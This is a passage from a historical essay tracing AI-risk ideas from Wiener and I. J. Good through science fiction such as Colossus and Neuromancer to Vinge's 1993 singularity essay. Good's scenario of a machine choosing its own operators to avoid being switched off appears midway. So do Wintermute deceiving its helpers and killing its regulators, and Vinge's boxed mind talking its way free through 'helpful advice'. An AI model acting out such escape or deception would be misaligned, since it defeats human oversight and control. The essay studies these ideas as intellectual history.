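Wiener looked for help outside engineering. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), he described warning trade union leaders about automation. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints part of that introduction. A few senior union officials listened with sympathy, but little else came of it. He saw no way to suppress the new science and could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". By 1954, two large meetings with business managers had made him more hopeful. His remedies for the institutional threat were still much weaker than his diagnosis, because they relied on the unions' interest and the managers' conscience. He did not work out how anyone might govern a corporation that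 lacked both.

Wiener combined the two arguments in *God and Golem, Inc.* He described the "gadget worshiper", an organiser, found under both capitalism and communism, who prefers machines to people because machines never talk back. The gadget worshiper also likes to have a machine to blame for a terrible decision, and Wiener expected the official who launched the next atomic war to ease his conscience this way. He then asked who would write the rules of the war game. Generals would lose their purpose if they admitted that nuclear war was senseless, and missile companies would lose an ideal market. Many people would therefore have a reason to repeat the father's mistake with the monkey's paw and wish for the money without adding that the son must live. On this account, an organisation may give a machine a bad goal because the goal suits the organisation, and skilled programming cannot correct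 that. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers might get the upper hand, he again said the danger lay in people, whom he accused of intellectual laziness and a worship of gadgetry.

Fiction contributed little to Wiener's suspicion of organisations, which his experience of war research and American industry explains better than any book does. He did mention Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". In it, a corporation manufactures artificial workers, undercuts the price of human labour and sells to employers and governments until the workers revolt. The play is as much about institutions as any cyberpunk story, but Wiener cited it only for its picture of the undemanding servant.

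### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician, had discussed intelligent machines with Turing at Bletchley Park. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He then gave the argument that made the paper famous:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
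2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

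The fourth step needs an assumption about how hard each improvement is. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. If every later design is equally hard, the successor needs one year, the next machine six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, however many generations follow. But if each design is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes two years, and people have time to react. Good's short argument does not establish which case is realistic. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

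The condition in the fifth step is circular, because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, but people could trust the explanation only if the machine were already docile. In 1959, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, he had written that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he rejected switching off the power as a safeguard. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and finally have them imprisoned or executed. This resembles the way the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" remove their critics from positions of influence, though Good could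 also have found the method in histories of court politics.

Right after the condition about docility, in a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good wrote, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." He added that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He named no story, and "this point" could mean either the intelligence explosion or the problem of control. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* had described a chain of self-improving machines in 1932, but nothing shows that Good had read it. His remark proves that he knew the idea was current in fiction and wasn't embarrassed by that, but not that he got the idea there.

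Good, however, told a former pupil in 1996 that he had written the paper after looking into artificial neural networks, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a 2013 book by Barrat. Barrat dates the idea to talks that Good gave around 1962, after IBM had asked him to assess the perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns. The 1959 passage shows that this date is a few years too late, but the passage comes from a lecture called *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, so it supports Good's account of where the idea came from.

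### Minsky, Good and *2001*

Marvin Minsky gave the clearest testimony about a magazine story. After Asimov died in 1992, Minsky recalled that he had never stopped thinking about how minds might work since *Runaround* appeared in *Astounding*, when he was fourteen. His recollection is the strongest grade of evidence, although he gave it fifty years later in tribute to a dead writer. He did not credit the story with teaching him to fear robots or to control them with the Three Laws. In 1966 he did predict, much as Good had, that once programs could really improve themselves "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

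By then filmmakers were learning from the scientists. Stanley Kubrick consulted both Minsky and Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew. Minsky later recalled advising Kubrick to show HAL's interior as plain black boxes instead of brightly labelled parts. Good advised on supercomputers, but his advice is less well recorded. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, which fits Good's belief that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. HAL breaks down in the novel because officials have ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. There is clear evidence that the scientists helped make HAL plausible, but no comparable evidence that they suggested why it kills.

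### The five questions

Wiener needs two columns here, because his two arguments give different answers.

| | Turing, 1951 | Wiener on literal machines | Wiener on organisations | Good, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the machine? | Scientists, in spite of opposition | Industry and the armed forces | Managers, officials and generals | People first, then machines |
| What is the source of danger? | Greater intelligence | A goal that leaves out what people want | Profit, power and the wish to avoid blame | Greater intelligence without docility |
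| How fast does it come? | Soon after machines begin to think | Faster than people can understand | Ten to twenty years, or under five after a war | As an explosion, probably before 2000 |
| What goes wrong? | Machines take control | The machine succeeds at a ruinous cost | Mass unemployment, or a war nobody feels responsible for | People lose control |
| Who can fix it? | Nobody is named | People who state their purposes well and can still intervene | Unions and responsible managers, he hoped | The machine itself, if it is docile |
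| Link with fiction | Cites *Erewhon* | Cites fairy tales and "The Monkey's Paw" | Mentions *R.U.R.* in passing | Praises science fiction but names no story |

The engineer-hero does not appear in any of the four columns. Wiener wanted better engineering but thought it insufficient, and Good left the solution to the machine. The table also suggests that magazine stories were not necessary for imagining a runaway machine, since Turing found the idea in a Victorian novel and Wiener found the literal-minded servant in folklore.

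### Why later writers took up Good

Good had advised his readers to take science fiction seriously, but the people who made him famous mostly left out that advice. Vernor Vinge, who came across the 1965 paper after writing stories on the same theme, quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) without the remarks on science fiction. The Singularity Institute, the organisation Muehlhauser ran, opened a paper with Good's argument, then said it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation even before the condition about docility.

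Muehlhauser's timeline has entries for Butler, Čapek, Turing and several of Good's papers, but it does not mention Wiener, even in its reference list. Its 1947 entry credits the argument about literal-minded machines to Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*. That is fair, since Williamson published first, but if Muehlhauser knew the story in *Astounding* and overlooked Wiener's article in *Science*, he was probably better read in the fiction. The timeline also has an entry on an arms race between states, so it does not ignore institutions altogether.

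We can only guess why Good's version appealed more. His argument takes one paragraph and describes something only a machine could do, whereas Wiener's claim about corporations would hold even if nobody ever built a computer. Muehlhauser was collecting new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, and may not have seen a warning about bureaus and armies as one of them. Wiener also scattered his argument through books that deal with theology, artificial limbs and translation. Readers who liked stories about engineers may have preferred a technical problem to a political one, as the hypothesis would predict, but none of these documents shows that they compared the two before choosing.

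There is better evidence that AI researchers kept their distance from Wiener. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, later wrote that he had partly wanted to avoid cybernetics and having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Researchers in the new field had little reason to read Wiener. Some later writers on AI risk returned to his work. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* opens with surprise at how closely parts of the 1960 article match the site's own discussions. It first quotes the passages on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice.

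Good moved closer to an institutional explanation, though almost nobody knew it. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography for an award ceremony, but no one read it aloud. After Good died, Barrat got a copy from his former assistant. In the autobiography, Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

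## Machines of states and corporations in the New Wave and cyberpunk, 1964 to 1992

In a BBC radio interview in February 1967, the novelist J. G. Ballard attacked the kind of magazine fiction that Marvin Minsky had grown up on. He told the poet George MacBeth that American science fiction of 1930 to 1960 radiated a "tremendous confidence" that science and technology could solve every problem (MacBeth and Ballard, *The New Science Fiction*, 1967). *An Interview with J.G. Ballard* (Storm, 1969), recorded in July 1968, contains a fuller version of the complaint. Ballard traced the confidence to the popular magazines of the 1930s, with their biggest bridges and fastest machines. He said that people grew suspicious of science after Hiroshima and Auschwitz, "but SF didn't change".

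Ballard respected science. He had studied medicine and worked for about five years on a scientific journal, and he called scientific activity about the only mature activity there is. He disliked the public's image of science as a magic wand, which he thought *Astounding* promoted.

Ballard exaggerated. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Optimism and Pessimism* entry, Campbell wanted his writers to take a constructive attitude, but even before 1945 many *Astounding* stories showed a strong awareness of possible technological disaster. In the 1950s a rival magazine, *Galaxy*, specialised in cynical social satire. Franklin (2000), in *Computers in Fiction*, finds that stories about people depending too much on machines, or giving way to them, were commonplace by the 1930s. Hiroshima also influenced Jack Williamson's humanoids. Ballard's criticism therefore applies more to *Astounding*'s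 faith in experts than to its portrayal of machines.

### What *New Worlds* did differently

John Carnell, who edited *New Worlds* before Michael Moorcock, favoured sober stories about solving problems, though he also published most of Ballard's early work. In his first editorial, *A New Literature for the Space Age*, Moorcock (1964) held up the experimental novelist William S. Burroughs as a model for the genre. He admired Burroughs's portrayals of states that brainwash their citizens, and thought their desperate mood suited "our ad-saturated, Bomb-dominated, power-corrupted times".

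According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *New Worlds* entry, Moorcock was as polemical as Campbell, "though to very different ends". He printed factual social comment, collage and concrete poetry alongside the fiction in *New Worlds*. The newsagent chain W H Smith refused to carry the magazine, partly because of the obscene language in its serial *Bug Jack Barron*. The serial, a novel by Norman Spinrad, is about a television host and a tycoon who wants a legal monopoly on freezing the dead. In a passage quoted in Overland, Moorcock later recalled that the magazine had "believed in revolution".

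Computers were not central to any of this. Ballard wanted science fiction to explore "inner space", the meeting ground between the mind and the outside world, and he told Storm that advertising, television and "politics conducted as advertising" had turned everyday life into a kind of fiction. Someone worried about machines that persuade people could learn from this serious account of institutional power, though Ballard didn't include a thinking machine in it. In the 1960s, readers who wanted stories about AI had to look mostly at the edges of the movement or outside it.

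Of the writers whose machines matter most here, Harlan Ellison is generally counted as New Wave. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also counts John Brunner's dystopias of the late 1960s as New Wave, but it considers the label no longer very useful by 1975, when his *The Shockwave Rider* came out. D. F. Jones wrote in the same period but wasn't part of the movement. Philip K. Dick is harder to place. Carnell serialised one of his novels and Ellison included him in *Dangerous Visions*, but he was never part of Moorcock's circle, and he wrote "Autofac" nine years before Moorcock became an editor.

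### Factories that will not stop

Philip K. Dick published "Autofac" in *Galaxy* in 1955. In the story, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics builds a network of automatic factories before a five-year war, most of them underground, and gives them first claim on raw materials. By the end of the war, the Institute is gone and no one knows how to reset the network. The factories keep delivering goods to the survivors. They have already used up half a dozen basic minerals, and their search teams are looking for more.

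The survivors want to run industry themselves, so they look for a way to make the factories stop. O'Neill, the nearest thing they have to an expert, rejects a delivery of milk and complains that it is "pizzled", a meaningless word that he hopes will force the network to discuss it. A machine arrives and asks for a chemical analysis, and he tells it that a product is pizzled when nobody needs it. The machine answers that people need milk, that there are no cows, and that the network owns all the equipment for making a substitute. When O'Neill finally tells it to shut down, it explains that the factories will stop once outside production duplicates their own.

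The rule's condition for stopping is never met, because the network holds the equipment and takes the minerals that outside production would need. Yet the rule sounds sensible, since no one would want the supplies to stop before there was a replacement. O'Neill eventually sets two factories fighting over a scarce metal. That seems to work until the survivors find one still running underground and firing out metal seeds, each containing the beginnings of another factory.

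The machine says at the start of its visit that it is incapable of conceptual thought. The harm comes from a badly chosen stopping rule and from an institution that put production ahead of people, not from any hatred, concealment or special cleverness on the machine's part. Five years later, Wiener described a bottle factory with much the same fault.

*The school of science fiction*, a later post by a blogger named Federico that was shared on LessWrong, presents "Autofac" as an early picture of "unfriendly AI" rather than as a warning about institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this term for a machine that destroys people without hating them, because it has a use for what they are made of. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the Institute. Federico had failed to persuade his friends that friendly AI and "governmental reboot" were important problems, and one of his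 two explanations was that they hadn't read enough science fiction at the formative age.

The same post quotes at length from Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), in which a sympathetic computer helps a lunar colony win independence from Earth. Heinlein's professor compares planning a revolution to designing an electric motor, which should have no unnecessary parts. His narrator, a computer technician, improves the rebels' chain of command by treating it as a network that must keep working when some links fail. The phrase "governmental reboot" reflects a similar attitude. Federico is only one reader, and he was guessing about his friends, but his post shows that a reader could enjoy Dick's satire and still think about government as an engineer would.

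### Computers built for war

According to Franklin, machines that turn on the human race flourished in the fiction of the 1960s, and militaries built both of the machines he singles out. In Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the American president gives a computer complete control of the country's nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine can't panic. Its designers have sealed it inside a mountain, where neither they nor an enemy can switch it off. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Charles Forbin, who led the design, secretly conspires to disable the warheads, but Colossus finds out and offers humanity peace in return for obedience.

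In Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), America, Russia and China have each built a supercomputer because their war has become too complicated for people to manage. The three machines merge into one conscious mind, which kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive underground to torture. The machine hates its makers for giving it a mind that it can use only to fight. The narrator can end his companions' torture only by killing them.

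In both stories the danger begins with rival states. Each side builds its machine because it fears the other, and Colossus is out of reach because its builders wanted to protect it from enemy sabotage. A treaty might have prevented either disaster, but better engineering probably would not have. Once the machines are running, though, the states hardly matter. Generals and presidents, like everyone else, become victims of a single machine that nobody can control.

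This fits poorly with the hypothesis, because no machine in the well-known Golden Age stories is as malevolent as Ellison's, and Ellison was one of the New Wave's best-known American writers. A teenager could have picked up the idea of a rogue superintelligence more easily from *Dangerous Visions* and the writers associated with it than from *Runaround*.

American forces were at the time using computers in a way that neither author described. *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (Edwards, 1995) opens with Operation Igloo White, a bombing system that the US Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 at a cost of nearly $1 billion a year. Aircraft scattered sensors shaped like twigs and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, the supply route to communist forces in South Vietnam. When a sensor detected engine noise, body heat or the smell of urine, IBM computers in Thailand calculated the target's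 course and guided jets to a square on a map. The computers could also release the bombs. The process usually took five minutes at most, and in most cases no American saw what the bombs hit.

The Air Force said it had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. A 1971 Senate report pointed out that the kills claimed for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with decoys. The operation also created 13,000 civilian refugees. Nothing in Edwards's account suggests that the computers disobeyed anyone. They produced impressive figures that officials had every reason to accept. Igloo White began too late to have prompted *Colossus*, and it is closer to Wiener's warning about people who like to hide behind a machine than to anything in Jones or Ellison.

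### A state that rules through data

John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* deals directly with an obedient system, a single data network that covers North America and holds a file on everyone. Officials and large companies can read other people's secrets while keeping their own. The government also runs public betting on future events to learn what people expect, and it can adjust the odds to keep them calm. Its protagonist, Nick Haflinger, has escaped from Tarnover, a secret government school for gifted children. He has a code that lets him rewrite his records, so he can become a priest or a consultant and drop the identity when someone gets suspicious.

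The danger in the book comes from the network's owners, because the network works as they intend and no machine has goals of its own. Haflinger finds refuge in Precipice, a small Californian town that earthquake survivors built to live outside this system. He then writes a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through the network and that nobody can remove without destroying the network. It releases whatever governments and companies have been hiding to the public's detriment. The book ends with a national vote on two propositions, one of them about abolishing poverty, and Brunner asks the reader how they voted.

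In Brunner's story, the threat comes almost entirely from institutions, but the remedy comes from Haflinger, a lone programming genius. He is another engineer-hero, with the government as the faulty machine. Powell's job in *Runaround* ends when the robot returns with the selenium, whereas Haflinger's program only gives the public the information it needs, and voters still have to decide what to do. Of the stories from this period, Brunner's comes closest to offering a political remedy.

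The novel also had a documented effect on computing, though not on ideas about AI risk. In 1982 the Xerox researchers John Shoch and Jon Hupp described experiments with programs that moved between machines on a network. They credited the novel, which is about government secrecy, and took both the idea and the name "worms" from it.

It is hard to know how typical these stories were. The nearest thing to a count is Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980), which the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Warrick, Patricia S* entry calls impressively thorough, though concentrated on Asimov. Warrick selected 225 stories and novels about robots and computers from 1930 to 1977, chose thirty-three features to record, and used a computer to compare them. She sorted the fictional worlds into three kinds:

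- **Isolated systems** contain one or two characters and a single clear problem. Powell and Donovan's trouble on Mercury would fit here.
- **Closed systems** are static societies in which people have little freedom to change anything. Most of the modern examples are dystopias.
- **Open systems** change as their inhabitants explore and learn, and people and machines can live together peacefully.

Warrick thought the open systems made the best science fiction and the closed ones the worst. She also complained that many authors relied on stock conventions instead of understanding the science. She found much of the genre too gloomy about technology, which was nearly the reverse of Ballard's complaint that it was too confident. Her survey can't show how often the real danger was the machine's owner, because its main types of plot were conflict and puzzle-solving. "Autofac" and *Colossus* would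 both count as conflicts between people and machines, whatever part the Institute or the two governments had played.

### Gibson and the engineers' future

William Gibson's story "The Gernsback Continuum" (1981) is about a photographer haunted by the confident, by then dated, future that Ballard had attacked. He takes a job photographing the surviving American buildings of the 1930s and 1940s whose designers had promised a gleaming world to come, and he begins to see that world. Enormous flying-wing airliners pass overhead, and the freeway seems about to widen to eighty lanes. An acquaintance explains that these are "semiotic phantoms", pieces of shared imagery that have come to exist on their own.

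One night he sees a city of searchlights and white marble, and a couple standing in front of it beside a car with a shark fin. They are white, blond and entirely pleased with themselves. The scene reminds him of Hitler Youth propaganda. He gets rid of the visions by filling his head with the worst of the real present, including a film called *Nazi Love Motel*.

In his Programmable Mutter essay, Henry Farrell reads the story as a sly history of the genre and connects it with Hugo Gernsback's interest in technocracy. The engineers' machines all work in the dream, and that is what frightens the photographer. The people there have never heard of pollution, the limits of fossil fuel, or "foreign wars it was possible to lose", and they have no need to ask who has been left out. Gibson is attacking the engineers' framing, which omits everything that might have required politics. The story is also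 partly a caricature, since Gernsback himself had printed mockery of the technocrats.

Gibson recalled on the Random House site that while working on *Neuromancer* he felt "a smoldering resentment" at what the genre he had loved as a teenager seemed to have become. This is a later memory, but the 1981 story supports it, so his motive is reasonably clear.

### The company, the police and the AI

*Neuromancer* (Gibson, 1984) places an AI in a world where, as Edwards observes, transnational corporations have replaced nation-states as the main form of large-scale organisation. The hero, Case, is a burnt-out hacker. A man called Armitage pays for the surgery that lets Case work again, and has sacs of poison placed in his body to keep him loyal. Case and Molly, a bodyguard, both work for Armitage, but neither knows who is paying Armitage.

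They learn that the money comes from Wintermute, an AI that belongs to Tessier-Ashpool. This family firm also owns most of the space resort Freeside. No one has traded a share in the company for over a hundred years. Its members clone themselves and take turns in frozen sleep, so outsiders can't tell which generation is in charge. Case dreams of a wasps' nest with the company's logo on its side. The image recalls Wiener's "machines of flesh and blood", organisations that use people as parts.

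Wintermute legally has limited Swiss citizenship, but Tessier-Ashpool owns its basic software and the computer it runs on. The Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind that helps Case, compares this to owning someone's brain while their thoughts have Swiss citizenship.

Wintermute's makers have also limited its intelligence, and an international police force, the Turing Registry, enforces the limits. An AI may earn money and buy itself time for its own projects, but according to the Flatline the police will wipe it as soon as it starts working out how to become smarter. Every AI has, in his phrase, "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". This is a safeguard against Good's intelligence explosion. The Turing police arrest Case for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence".

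Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it hires people to do it. Its method goes roughly like this:

1. It finds Colonel Willis Corto, a soldier whose commanders sent him on a doomed raid against Russia, and builds the personality called Armitage in what is left of his mind.
2. Through Armitage it recruits Case and Molly, who each know only part of the plan.
3. It supplies a Chinese military virus that can break through an AI's defences. Case traces the seller, a Frankfurt firm, through a chain of owners until he arrives at Tessier-Ashpool.
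4. Case and Molly use the virus, along with a physical break-in at the family's home, to free Wintermute and join it to a second AI, Neuromancer.

In the third and most revealing step, the AI buys the weapon it will use against its owner's safeguards from one of the owner's subsidiaries. Case had at first assumed that the parent company must be behind the operation, because AIs weren't allowed any autonomy. The Flatline can't see how anyone would tell the company's moves from its AI's. An investigator looking only for a disobedient machine will find an ordinary sequence of corporate purchases, but no director of the company ordered them.

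The police also pick up the trail through money. Wintermute paid for Case's surgery by giving the clinic a new procedure, and the patents made the owner rich enough to gain control of three medical research groups, which attracted the Registry's attention. Its three agents find Case at his hotel, but Wintermute kills them with Freeside's drones and machinery before they can take him to Geneva.

Wintermute fits the rogue superintelligence model well. It deceives its helpers, murders the regulators, and escapes the limits on its intelligence. But Marie-France Tessier, one of the firm's founders, deliberately built in its drive to merge with Neuromancer. After she died, the rest of the family kept the machines separate. The conflict over what the AI should become is therefore also a dispute within the firm about its own future.

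The freed AI tells Case that it has become the whole network and has found another of its kind near Alpha Centauri. It does not destroy humanity, and when Case asks how things are different, it replies that they aren't. Gibson leaves open what such a mind would want, so readers can find this ominous or reassuring. Earlier in the novel, the Flatline warns that no one can grasp an AI's motives, and later writers on AI risk would make a similar argument.

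| Story | Who builds it? | Source of danger | How fast? | What goes wrong? | Who can fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Autofac" | A wartime institute | A stopping rule that can never apply | Years | Factories use up what people need | The survivors, but only for a time |
| *Colossus* | Rival governments | A machine with every missile and no off switch | Days to weeks | It enforces peace by threatening to kill | Nobody, though its designer tries |
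| "I Have No Mouth" | Three rival militaries | A machine's hatred | One war, then endless torture | Near-extinction | Nobody |
| *The Shockwave Rider* | Government and companies | Their secret use of everyone's data | Already under way | People lose privacy and any say in their lives | A hacker, then the voters |
| *Neuromancer* | A family firm | An AI's drive to grow, and the firm's secrecy | Months of planning | The AI kills its regulators and frees itself | The Turing police, who fail |

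The main change from the Golden Age table is in the first column, where governments, armies and companies now build the machines, for reasons the writers take seriously. The danger changes much less. A machine with aims of its own still drives three of the five plots, and a reader of *Neuromancer* met both threat models at once, so this fiction differs from the older fiction in emphasis.

Gibson also complicates the last column. His novel has an international regulator backed by treaties and able to destroy an illegal AI, which is more than any Golden Age story offers. But its agents are bullies who threaten to shoot Case, and the plot encourages readers to want him to escape. The hackers' independence also appealed to the Extropians, a mostly libertarian circle of the 1990s that wanted to use technology to go beyond human limits. A young reader could finish the novel with a vivid idea of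 corporate power and no more respect for regulation than Campbell had.

### Other versions of the same future

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator*, released in the same year as *Neuromancer*, an American defence computer called Skynet decides that all people are a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and starts a nuclear war. Edwards connects both works with the news of the time. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a space-based missile shield that would depend on the most advanced software ever written, and the Pentagon's research agency announced a controversial programme in military AI. The public also learned that the computers meant to warn of a nuclear attack had a long history of failure. In 1984, computer scientists who opposed these plans founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility because they worried about what a state might do with computers.

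Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), from which technology companies later borrowed product ideas, focuses much more on institutions than *Neuromancer* does. Franchises have replaced most of the American government, and the Mafia runs a pizza delivery business. The villain is a communications magnate who spreads a virus that can disable programmers' minds. The most capable software in the book is a polite, obedient librarian program.

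Joshua Raulerson's study *Singularities* (2013) follows the division into later fiction. In the chapter *Two Posthumanisms, Three Singularities*, he contrasts Vernor Vinge, whose "True Names" (1981) had already sent hackers into a shared network, with successors to cyberpunk such as Rudy Rucker and Charles Stross. In Raulerson's account, Vinge regards a leap beyond human intelligence as inevitable but impossible to describe, while Rucker and Stross describe it anyway. He also identifies a third group of writers, who accept sweeping technical change but refuse to let it obscure "a more fundamental social reality". These writers may think an intelligence explosion as likely as Vinge does, but they disagree with him about whether it would make ordinary questions about power and money obsolete.

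Raulerson's last example is Robert Chase's story "Soldier of the Singularity" (2008). A psychiatrist at a field hospital interviews a captured robot from an army whose commanding AI calls itself the Singularity and claims to be the next stage of evolution. The Singularity turns out to be a hoax, and the robot is a teenage girl in a metal shell who has come to believe she is a machine through trauma and indoctrination.

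Most people never read these books. Portella (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, argues that the most popular fiction about intelligent machines taught audiences to fear a robot uprising rather than a technocratic society that hands control to faulty, mindless automatic systems. "Autofac" closely matches the second danger, but Portella's examples are nearly all famous films, including *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. If he is right about their effect, films are a serious alternative to the hypothesis, because people could have got the idea of a runaway machine from the cinema whether they had never opened a copy of *Astounding* or had read a great deal of Gibson.

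## Vinge, the Extropians and the singularity, 1965 to 1998

Vernor Vinge is the best-documented link between the science fiction magazines and the later warnings about AI, because he returned to one idea in stories, essays and interviews for more than forty years. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, his first story, "Apartness", came out in Moorcock's *New Worlds* in June 1965. It is about explorers who find the descendants of white South African refugees in Antarctica, and has no thinking machine in it. "Bookworm, Run!" followed in March 1966 in Campbell's *Analog*, which he had renamed from *Astounding* in 1960. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, and wrote mostly in the summer and Christmas breaks.

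### The story Campbell turned down

In "Bookworm, Run!", government scientists link a chimpanzee's brain to a computer, and he becomes clever enough to escape. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human being with such a link. In a note to the story in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), he recalled once trying something similar. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

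Vinge reported these words about twenty years later, so they may not be exact. The evidence for when he had the idea is better, because the end of the published story already mentions how radically such a link might change things.

Campbell's objection was about craft. A writer can invent a chimpanzee as clever as a person by giving it human thoughts, but to work out the plans of a mind far above the human level, the writer would need to be that clever too. This was especially awkward for Vinge because he wrote "hard" science fiction, which tries to follow real science to its consequences. He also loved the vast future histories of Olaf Stapledon, a British novelist of the 1930s. He told the interviewer Blaschke in 2003 that these tastes conflicted, because something more intelligent would probably have replaced people long before anyone founded an interstellar empire.

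Vinge named the problem in 1982, at an artificial intelligence conference where he sat on a panel with Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the audience that nobody could understand what happened after machines surpassed human intelligence. It occurred to him, probably while he was speaking, that this was like a black hole, from which an observer can get only a few kinds of information, and he called it a singularity. To illustrate the idea, he liked to say that a time traveller could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain in a day or two, but could never explain it to a goldfish.

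Vinge had turned a novelist's difficulty in imagining the future into a claim about the world. That difficulty alone can't support the claim, because writers may be unable to imagine something that will never happen. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence for a separate reason, the steady improvement of computer hardware. The fiction contributed the idea that the future would be unknowable after superhuman intelligence arrived.

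When Blaschke asked whether the singularity owed more to his science fiction or to his mathematics, Vinge replied, "I can't say which would be a heavier influence." He added that mathematics gave him no special authority on the subject, and that most people who thought about technical progress ran into the idea independently. The answer was cautious, given that admirers had long credited him with the idea. Campbell's letter is therefore good evidence of how Vinge came to feel the problem, but not good evidence that the idea depended on magazines.

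To keep writing fiction, Vinge divided the galaxy of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) into zones and made superhuman intelligence impossible in some of them, an assumption he called magical. Scientists in the novel wake an ancient AI, the Blight, which destroys or absorbs millions of civilisations while the heroes hunt for a device called the Countermeasure. The novel is a clear case of rogue superintelligence with a technical remedy. Vinge argued in his essay a year later that such a remedy was unlikely.

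### Hackers and their true names

Vinge's "True Names" (1981) belongs to a different tradition. Noah Smith notes in *Go read some Vernor Vinge* (Noahpinion) that critics often treat it as the founding work of cyberpunk. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their legal identities, because anyone who learns a hacker's "true name" has power over them. Federal agents discover the identity of one hacker, Roger Pollack, and force him to spy on the others.

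A secretive newcomer, the Mailman, is gaining control of the world's computer systems. Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, discover that he is a program. A government security agency created him as an experiment in protecting its systems, then left him running by mistake. He thinks so slowly that he avoids live conversation. The two hackers beat him by taking over much of the network themselves, and then give up that power.

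Campbell would have liked the rogue machine and the skilled people who defeat it. But these experts are outlaws, and the state built the machine and threatened the only people able to stop it. No company plays a comparable part. The story featured the free hacker and the hostile state three years before *Neuromancer* added a family firm that owns an AI.

In the 1980s Vinge was, in Smith's words, "a staunch libertarian", and his villains were often meddling officials. In *The Peace War* (1984), university administrators use a new technology to take over the world, and independent inventors stop them. In "The Ungoverned" (1985), a state invades a society without government and fails to conquer it. Smith finds that Vinge later changed his mind. The inventors of *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) depend on military money, and in *Rainbows End* (2006) the armed forces protect the public from terrorists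 with advanced technology.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended." He would be surprised, he wrote, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge described four routes:

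- Researchers might build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up".
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human brain itself.

Vinge accepted I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but thought Good had missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that the machine he described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

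He then considered ways to control it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed outside. Vinge had little doubt that, within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would produce "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

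Vinge called a human mind that only ran faster "weak superhumanity". He expected strong superhumanity to be a different kind of mind, and doubted that a thousand years of high-speed thinking would give a dog any human insight.

A fast prisoner would have plenty of time, as Vinge argues, but time alone would not free it. If the masters accepted only yes or no answers, or had the discipline to ignore every suggestion, the prisoner might not escape. Vinge's case is strongest if the masters want to use what the prisoner tells them, and they would have had little reason to build it otherwise.

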